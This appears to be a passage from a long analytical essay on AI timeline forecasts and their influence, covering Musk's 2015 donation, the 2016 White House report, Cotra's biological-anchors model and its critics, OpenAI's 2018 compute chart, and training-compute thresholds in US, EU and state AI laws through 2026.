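
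### Musk's $10 million

Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 2 August 2014, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 15 January 2015 he promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute had just held a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico and published an open letter that many leading AI researchers signed.

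Siegel (2015) reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* that Musk publicly said he was giving the money because he agreed with the leading researchers who considered AI safety important. The Future of Life Institute likewise wrote that this "widespread agreement" had moved him. At least one supporter who circulated the call for proposals partly credited Bostrom's book, but Musk's statement mentioned neither the book nor a date for the arrival of advanced AI.

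In November 2014 Musk wrote that "something seriously dangerous" could happen within five years, or "10 years at most". According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, he meant the comment to be private, and it appeared on the website Edge by mistake. A private statement made two months before the gift is better evidence of his thinking than a press release, and it suggests that a short timeline contributed to his sense of urgency. Musk attributed the timeline to direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, and the comment doesn't show that he got it from Bostrom or Kurzweil. According to the website Emerj, he had also called AI dangerous on CNBC in June 2014, before he recommended the book, and explained there that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company to keep an eye on the field.

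Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants, for which about $6 million of Musk's money was available. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the funder added $1,186,000. Its staff thought human-level AI was plausible "sometime this century", with extremely good or catastrophic consequences, and saw a rare chance to draw mainstream academics into a new field. The stakes and the opportunity mattered more than the forecast, which was so loose that it could hardly have determined the timing of the grant.

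Open Philanthropy thought that without its money, the additional projects would very probably not have been funded in this round, though some might have found other funders. This is unusually good evidence that the grant made a difference, but it does not show that Bostrom's book led to the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that one of the staff involved had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so his ideas could have reached the funder without the book.

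The money paid for 37 projects. Some teams studied how machines could learn human preferences by observing behaviour. Others worked on AI that explains its decisions, on human control of weapons, or on AI's economic effects. A MIRI project dealt directly with superintelligence. Bostrom's institute shared a £1 million grant with a Cambridge centre, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Much of this research would be useful even if AGI were a century away.

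Musk also helped found OpenAI in 2015. Metz writes that its explicit goal was to create superintelligence with safeguards, and that this message clearly aligned Musk with Bostrom. If Bostrom's book influenced Musk's decision, it helped start another company racing to build the technology Bostrom had warned about.

### The White House's answer

By 2016 the warnings had become prominent enough for governments to respond. In October the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which noted that influential industry leaders had drawn attention to fears of superintelligence. The council concluded that these long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued mainly that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It said that work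 on present problems of security, privacy and safety would build the capacity to handle later ones. It also recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising".

Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its own report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, the same month. The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole sector but wanted the ethical and social questions examined immediately. It proposed a standing commission on AI.

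The American policy was reasonable in 2016 because researchers had no general-purpose system to test, and nobody knew what rules would make one safe. The claim that the same policies would be enough in either case was weaker, because safety work may need a long head start. Muehlhauser compared the problem to making Microsoft Windows unhackable in three years, which would be hopeless unless other teams had already spent decades designing secure systems from scratch. He acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how well the comparison held.

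The council's forecast is harder to defend. The covering letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" within twenty years, and the text claimed a consensus among private-sector experts that it was at least decades away. Yet a footnote gave the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only fourteen years away. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a 10% chance by 2024 and 50% by 2050, which implies roughly a 25% chance by 2036.

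*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a larger survey from 2016, answered by 352 machine-learning researchers, 21% of those contacted. Together they gave a 50% chance within 45 years that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10% chance within nine years. AI Impacts noted that comparable forecasts were later than in earlier surveys, which supports the council's view that AGI was probably decades away. But the survey does not make arrival within twenty years very unlikely, particularly because its definition was much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's.

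The council also had recent evidence that experts could be too cautious. It noted in its report that the best error rate on a well-known image-recognition test had fallen from 26% to 3.5% in four years, a pace that surprised researchers. In January 2016 DeepMind had revealed a program that could beat a professional at the board game Go, which even leading researchers had expected to take another decade. But the council emphasised the risk of excessive optimism, citing Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, when it actually took forty. The council's twenty-year forecast runs until 2036, six years after Kokotajlo's current median for a more demanding level of AI.

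## Biological anchors and the funders of AI safety

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world by 2036. The same year, the White House called human-level AI very unlikely within two decades. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, probably supplied most of the money in AI safety, so it had reason to check Karnofsky's guess. Ajeya Cotra, one of its analysts, built a model to do this and posted the result on LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. Its median was about 2050. More than a hundred later posts and comments on LessWrong and a sister forum link to the report.

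Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, a term Open Philanthropy defines by the technology's effect on the economy. In Daniel Filan's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she told Filan that it would make growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. This is growth of about 32% a year. The definition does not specify what kind of AI would do this. For the calculation, Cotra imagined a single trained model, copied widely enough to have that effect, and asked when a developer could afford to train it.

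### How much computation training would take

Kurzweil and Moravec had asked when a computer could run something like a brain. Cotra thought they had left out the computation needed to find the right program through training, which is larger than the computation needed to run it.

Cotra began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The central figure, 10¹⁵, is based on the assumption that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, which each fire once a second and perform about one operation each time. Cotra multiplied this figure by ten because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and takes more resources to make.

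She then estimated the training computation from past experience of how much data a model needs for its size. For a model this large, it came to roughly H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the "effective horizon length", the number of seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback in about a second, but for one that plays the video game StarCraft, feedback on whether it won may take ten minutes. Because nobody knew what horizon transformative work would require, Cotra used three ranges: up to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

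Her other three anchors were stranger. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up, which gives only 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this estimate greatly, because AI systems learn much more slowly than people and somebody would probably have already built a model that needed so little computation. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. It multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at once and by 10⁵ FLOP per second per animal, treating the average animal as a tiny worm. The genome anchor is based on a program with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained over a long horizon.

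The table uses the medians in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* (2022). The costs are based on 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, Cotra's estimate for 2020.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | $10¹¹ |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% or 20% | $10¹⁵ |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | $10¹⁶ |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | $3 × 10¹⁷ |
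| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% | $10²⁰ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | $10²⁴ |

Epoch AI lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, while Scott Alexander's review of the report, *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), reverses the two figures. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the work. Equal weights gave a similar median but quite different probabilities for the next five to ten years, the period that mattered most to a funder.

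### From computation to a date

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected developers to spend $1 billion on the largest training run of 2025, and to double that every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions produce a date. In 2025, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which turned out to be very close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. By then, better algorithms would have cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 7.5 × 10³³, leaving a gap of 7.3 orders of magnitude. Cheaper hardware closes 0.12 of an order of magnitude a year, better algorithms another 0.12, and larger budgets 0.15. At this combined rate of 0.39 a year, the gap would close after almost nineteen years, in about 2044. The cap on spending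 would delay this by roughly a year.

The full model repeated this calculation across a wide range of values for each anchor and combined the results. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052 or 2053, depending on the account, and Cotra rounded it to 2050. She also gave a conservative median of 2090 and an aggressive one of 2040, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

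Even huge disagreements about the threshold change these dates little. Making the horizon a thousand times longer adds only about eight years, at least until the caps take effect. Alexander was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050 even though the estimates of training computation were seventeen orders of magnitude apart. Exponential growth explains much of this agreement, so the agreement is weak evidence that the anchors are right. When he changed the weights and made several other inputs more cautious, the median moved only to about 2065.

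### The argument goes public

Cotra did not want the forecast to circulate widely. She asked readers not to post its key graphs on social media, because the numbers were unsettled and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She also told Filan that some people she respected feared a polished report would become popular among technology investors and draw more money into building AI.

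Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, presented the argument to a general audience in a 2021 blog series called "The Most Important Century". He argued that AI able to automate scientific research could lead to a radically different future within the lifetimes of many people now alive. His *Forecasting transformative AI* explained Cotra's model without the mathematics and called it the best available method for estimating when transformative AI would arrive, though less trustworthy than climate models. Technical reviewers had found the model's treatment of task length the most contentious part.

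Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A survey of AI researchers implied similar figures. Another Open Philanthropy report, based on little more than how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested, gave only 8%, 13% and 20% for the same years. Karnofsky used it to check whether an early date was too outlandish to consider.

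Forecasts depended heavily on the choice of model. Epoch AI later combined five forecasting models and gave biological anchors half the weight. The combined median was still 2089, because the other four models all gave lower probabilities for 2050 than biological anchors did.

Karnofsky admitted that no robust expert consensus supported his numbers and that the people discussing them were a small, insular group. He thought waiting for a mature field of AI forecasting would be like waiting decades for climate science to mature before cutting emissions. He also hoped that publicity would attract anyone who could refute the argument. That is a good reason to publish a forecast, but a lack of refutations would be a weaker reason to believe it, since experts may ignore an argument they find silly.

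### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI, attacked the whole approach in December 2021 in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI by asking when computers could draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky thought people saw that mistake because they knew how brains and chips use energy, and missed the same mistake about computation only because they didn't know how the brain uses it or how a future AGI would.

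He also objected to assuming that new ideas steadily reduce the computation AI needs. By his reckoning, Cotra's rate implied that someone using 2006 techniques could match any AI of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation, even though researchers in 2006 still struggled to train a network a dozen layers deep.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, replied with figures from chess that partly support both sides. Modern algorithms would have cut the 1995 computer chess champion's spending on computation about fiftyfold, while modern hardware would have cut it by far more than a thousandfold. But more hardware alone could not have made the 1995 program play like a 2015 one. Hardware therefore seems the better guide to the cost of reaching an existing level of ability, while new ideas may determine when a higher level becomes possible.

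Cotra had already told Filan that her model assumes some amount of computation in the biological range would let researchers train transformative AI within a few years if they had it today. Someone who gives that assumption a 10% chance should give transformative AI no more than a 10% chance of arriving this century. Cotra's real disagreement with Yudkowsky is about this assumption, and changing the weights on the anchors does not settle it.

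Karnofsky defended the anchors as a way to bound the date, not pinpoint it. He argued that repeating the work of evolution would be an extremely wasteful way to create intelligence, so by the time anything like it is affordable, researchers will probably have found a cheaper way. This is a sensible argument for expecting transformative AI at some point, but it does little to help a funder choose between 2035 and 2060. On Alexander's more cautious inputs, the evolution anchor probably would not become affordable until after 2100.

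Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's point with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ships until one is as large as the Moon, and predicts that spaceships will arrive in 2052. The best reply Alexander could find was that developers with enough computation could in principle replace understanding with brute force. A new idea would then only reduce the computation needed for something already possible, and Cotra had included such reductions in her model.

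Yudkowsky also complained that forecasters always seem to place advanced AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett tested this rule on a collection of past predictions and found that it fit poorly until he removed every date after 2100, when the typical forecast became 25 years ahead. Even if the rule holds, it doesn't show whether a forecast is too early or too late. Moravec had expected the best computers to match the brain by 2010, which was too early for human-level AI. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was too late, because someone would probably find a more efficient method before 2050.

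### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra soon moved towards Yudkowsky's view of the date, though not of the method. In August 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036, roughly double her earlier figure. She had decided that AI that automates most AI research would be enough, since it could quickly produce the rest, and that developers might train it with short horizons. In the arithmetic above, switching from the medium to the short horizon brings the date forward by about six years. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this brings the date forward by another two and a half years. In a later comment she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, but for a much less demanding milestone.

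In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in early 2026, Alexander judged that Cotra's forecast had been about right on spending and hardware prices but far too low on algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, so the same amount of computation could do three times as much as the year before. He took these numbers from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data and projections to grade Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. With Epoch AI's numbers, it gave 2030.

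The same correction works for the medium-horizon example. The table changes only the growth rates, keeping the anchor and the 2025 budget fixed, and applies no caps.

| Growth rates | Yearly growth in effective compute after 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, from 2020 | 2.5-fold | 2044 |
| The same, but algorithms improve threefold a year | 5.6-fold | 2032 |
| All of Epoch AI's | 10.7-fold | 2030 |

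Alexander says Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, which is higher than her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply. With either figure, the algorithms account for most of the error.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress on transformative AI because researchers can't optimise for it directly. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier had become easy. Even Hernandez and Brown's rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been much too low.

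Other critics had noticed the weakness in time. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two hasty estimates, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and falling prices where she should have used ranges. Her model's forecast therefore looked more certain than it was, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider central.

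Alexander is too generous when he treats the corrected date as a success for the method. The new data confirm that effective compute grew quickly, but they don't test whether a brain-sized model with a medium horizon is the right threshold. He notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but forecasters who learned to think about timelines from Cotra's report helped form that opinion, and Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*. Some readers still defend the original date. One wrote in late 2025 that about 2050 remained a reasonable median for AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster.

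### What the forecast did to the money

Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy would have cared most about whether there was a good case for a "tens of percent" chance of transformative AI within ten to twenty years. If there was, the funder would give AI a larger share of its money and make more specific bets, since it could probably already name the companies and kinds of model that would matter. If transformative AI was at least thirty years away, slower projects, such as working with high-school students or trying to influence political parties, would look better.

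The report supported the earlier dates, but Open Philanthropy was already planning around them. Karnofsky had published his 10% estimate four years before, so it cannot have come from Cotra's model. Karnofsky wrote that the organisation produced its forecasting reports to inform grantmaking, and this one seems mainly to have given the staff better reasons for an existing policy. It may still have prevented a change in that policy, since Cotra said that finding no plausible route to transformative AI within thirty years would have changed the organisation's priorities. Cotra also expected the report to help persuade people outside the organisation.

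Cotra's 2022 revision is a cleaner test, because her median moved ten years earlier while the funder stayed the same. She wrote that the change should in theory have shifted money from biological risks to AI. It did not, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the staff to find and assess grants. She expected the largest effect to be that she would feel "less sheepish" about expressing urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety. A rise in total spending after 2020 would be hard to attribute to her original report, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 a few months before she posted it.

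Another large funder, the Future Fund, announced a prize in September 2022 for arguments that would change its views on AI, including its timelines. The fund was the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. The prizes are good evidence that funders thought timelines mattered to their decisions, but they do not show that a new forecast ever redirected a grant.

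Yudkowsky believes that the forecast influenced grants for the worse. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), he claimed that long timelines and low estimates of the danger had controlled funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the views they would use to judge MIRI's applications. If so, the report's median of 2050 made the funder act with less urgency than it should have, even though the same report supported a real chance of transformative AI by 2036. Yudkowsky had a stake in the matter, since MIRI, his own institute, was competing for the money, but he did ask for evidence against his account.

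Yudkowsky had asked whether anyone with shorter timelines controlled substantial funding. Several people replied that influential figures had expected AI much sooner. One described a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which eight participants gave medians from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Another thought that people close to Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report. These replies show that the funder's circle was divided, but none of the respondents identified a grant that someone had approved because of shorter timelines.

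A reply to the same LessWrong post may explain why the record is so thin. The writer remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous.

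## OpenAI's 2018 compute chart and laws that count computation

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) described a trend that seemed to support short timelines, at a time when people close to Open Philanthropy were asking for secrecy about them. It reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth of about 11.5-fold a year. The total increase was already 300,000-fold, whereas Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Five years later, governments began to use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate.

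### What OpenAI plotted

OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, ran from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks popular in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind revealed in 2017. Its logarithmic axis was in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or nearly 10²⁰ FLOP. Training AlexNet took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, and training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,900, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

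OpenAI counted operations directly when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by each chip's full speed, the days of training and the share of that speed achieved in practice, usually about a third. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep. If the figure for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high, the doubling time would rise only to about 3.7 months.

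The choice of systems matters more. OpenAI plotted well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and listed in an appendix some important work that had used little. One example was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That work used about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, so ranking 2017's AI research by compute would have put the year's most consequential result near the bottom.

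OpenAI gave no date for AGI and wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth in compute would last. But it thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon. It pointed out that start-ups were designing AI chips and that the largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

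### The chart in Congress

The week OpenAI published the chart, VentureBeat's *Computing power is shaping the future of AI* called the company's figures "some of the clearest metrics available" for why AI was growing faster. In June 2018, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman testified at a hearing of two House subcommittees. His written *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* cited the trend under the heading "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected". It gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI first published. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes that original figure, which OpenAI later corrected to 3.4 months.

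According to IPWatchdog (2018), Representative Dan Lipinski asked why Brockman seemed to think AI was advancing faster than the Government Accountability Office did, and Brockman answered with the chart. He expected large increases in compute for at least five more years but said nobody knew whether they would be enough to produce AGI.

Brockman asked the government to measure AI progress and prepare for international cooperation, but he did not propose a legal limit or threshold. A month before the chart appeared, his colleague Jack Clark had urged another House subcommittee to support AI measurement and forecasting (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). The chart therefore gave OpenAI new evidence for a request it was already making.

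### Why the growth could not last

Most of the growth in compute came from companies spending more. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) worked out how soon the money would run out. Compute was growing by about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, but the amount a dollar bought took four to twelve years to grow tenfold. Cheaper hardware therefore supplied 0.08 to 0.25 OOM a year, and growth in spending had to supply the other 0.78 to 0.95.

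Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and set an upper limit on spending of $200 billion, about 1% of American output and roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project. The limit is 4.3 orders of magnitude above the estimate, so the trend would reach it in four and a half to five and a half years. Carey calculated five to six years because of an error that made the growth rate slightly too low. A technology company able to spend $20 billion would reach its limit about a year sooner. Carey therefore called Brockman's expectation of five more years "a bold prediction".

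Carey also noted that the trend would pass some brain-based milestones before it became too expensive to sustain. On a middling estimate of the brain's speed, simulating a brain for eighteen years takes about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend would have reached that in three and a half years, but developers took about seven. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 could not do everything an eighteen-year-old can, but Carey had expected a machine to match one at that scale only if it learned as efficiently as a person.

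Readers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same chart. The essay *On AI and Compute* describes first seeing it as a faster Moore's law that would soon bring huge advances, then finding that other readers thought the trend would soon become too expensive to continue.

Lohn and Musser (2022) made a more detailed calculation in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A petaflop/s-day on Google's rented chips cost about $450. At that price, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost $1.65 million, although they thought the actual cost was probably closer to $4.6 million. The trend implied that a model about 300 times larger would be trained by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. The table shows what would have happened next if prices had stayed the same.

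| Date on the trend | A single training run would cost as much as |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) |
| May 2023 | The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP (about $450 billion) |
| June 2026 | The entire output of the United States |

Even if falling prices had doubled the amount of compute per dollar every two years, the last date would have moved only to May 2027.

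Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years if it had not already, and in fact it already had. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) pointed out that the compute used in the largest known training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued almost uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date.

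Growth then picked up again, though not to its old rate. Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months, while training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the record grew an average of about 2.8-fold a year. If it had kept growing 11.5-fold a year, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used more than 50,000 times as much computation as Grok 4.

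The critics were right that the rate was unaffordable, but slower exponential growth can still produce a large increase. Lohn and Musser thought researchers would probably turn from brute force towards more specialised methods. Instead, companies increased the training compute of their leading models about 10,000-fold after 2020 and kept making them more general.

### Computation in the statute book

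President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 600 times AlphaGo Zero's total. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first known model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

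The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold could pose "systemic risks", and the developer takes on extra duties unless it can show otherwise.

California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because a law aimed at the largest models might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less of developers but uses the same computation threshold.

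New York and Illinois have since adopted the same number, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). In Illinois, the heaviest duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Measure | Training compute (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 |
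| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | 10²⁶ | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10²⁶ | Bill, since revised |

Federal drafters have mostly kept the same number. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* uses it. That bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, along with the original training run.

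The main change between the two House texts of 2026 concerned revenue. The June draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, so a well-funded laboratory with no products could have trained the largest models without any duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill closed this gap by applying the basic duties to any developer that meets the compute threshold. President Trump's 2026 order on voluntary testing sets no numerical threshold and leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

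### Whether the chart led to the thresholds

There is no proof that OpenAI's chart led directly to any of these thresholds. Some members of Congress heard about the chart in Brockman's testimony, but that was five years before the executive order, and he was asking for something else. When OpenAI added older data to its analysis, it advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic research because some kinds of AI research were becoming too expensive.

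A fixed threshold is also a poor fit for the growth shown in the chart. Anyone who expected compute to grow 11.5-fold a year would have expected the largest models to reach ten times any fixed threshold within a year of first crossing it. The natural response would be a threshold that rises automatically. None of these measures has one, though several let officials revise the number.

A better explanation is that compute is easy to measure. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that algorithms and data are difficult to track but compute is "unusually quantifiable", which is as useful for writing a law as for drawing a chart. Legislators also needed a reason to think that compute mattered. Research on scaling provided one by finding that models trained with more compute generally perform better, a relationship Epoch AI cites as the reason compute is a useful proxy for ability. The chart could not provide this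 evidence because it plotted only the compute used to train AI systems, not what they could do.

Legislators copied the 10²⁶ threshold from existing rules. Crowell & Moring describe California's law as a model for Illinois's, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) found that the June House draft closely followed the state laws. The threshold now appears in at least eight orders, laws and bills, but these may reflect only one or two independent judgements about where the danger begins.

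The chart and the laws are more closely connected through people. Dario Amodei, first author on OpenAI's 2018 analysis, now runs Anthropic, where Clark also works. In October 2026 a draft bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵, was circulating in Congress. Some of the people who promoted measuring compute in 2018 evidently still think it useful, but the American standard of 10²⁶ was already three years old when the bill was circulating.

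### What a threshold catches and misses

The practical case for a compute threshold is strong. A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross one, using the same multiplication that OpenAI used for its chart. A company that runs 100,000 chips at a third of full speed, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, will reach 10²⁶ operations after about 35 days. An inspector could check the company's figure against the number of chips and the length of the run, without agreeing with it about what "dangerous" means. Tests of a model's abilities can come only after at least some of the training, and they may miss some abilities.

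A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations. This advantage is temporary, because Epoch AI's central projection is that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2030 figure is 61 in the cautious scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI, made this objection to Anthropic's draft, asking whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier and warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates complained instead that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety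 backlash* (2026).

Raising the threshold would answer Sacks's objection, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If algorithms let developers do three times as much with the same computation each year, as Alexander reported in his review of Cotra's forecast, then an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 had warned that a fixed number could end up covering routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training.

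Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover the newest and least understood models should rise with the largest training runs, which now grow about fivefold a year. If the aim is to catch every model able to help someone build a biological weapon, it should fall as algorithms improve. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an official would review the threshold at least every two years and take algorithmic efficiency into account, but could only raise it. This is hard to justify in a bill whose stated concern is catastrophic risk, because gains in algorithmic efficiency would often be a reason to lower the threshold.

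Developers can also make a model more capable with computation that the laws do not count. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the small model's own training and later fine-tuning but not the computation used to produce the stronger model. A distilled model may therefore stay far below the threshold even if it has learned much of what a model above the threshold can do.

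Another is to spend more computation when people use the model. Since September 2024, companies have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. Some of the difference probably comes from reinforcement learning, which the newer laws do count. But a user can get more out of the same model by having it work longer on a problem, or by running a thousand copies of it, without adding to its training total.

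"More compute means more danger" is still a reasonable guide when officials have to choose which of this year's general-purpose models to examine first. New abilities are most likely to appear in the largest training runs, and the few companies that can afford those runs can also afford the paperwork. The rule is misleading when used to compare models from different years or to justify ignoring every model below the compute threshold. A specialised biology model may be more dangerous than a far larger chatbot, which is presumably why the 2023 order gave such models a threshold a thousand times lower. The state laws that adopted the order's main threshold did not include the lower one for biology models.

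The SAFE AI Act, a federal draft of December 2026, could give the slogan a larger role. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would let the government set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include compute. A threshold that triggers an inspection can do some good even if it is badly placed, because the inspectors may find that a model is harmless. A cap on compute includes no such inspection, and it would slow the growth of dangerous abilities only to the extent that developers could not compensate with better algorithms.

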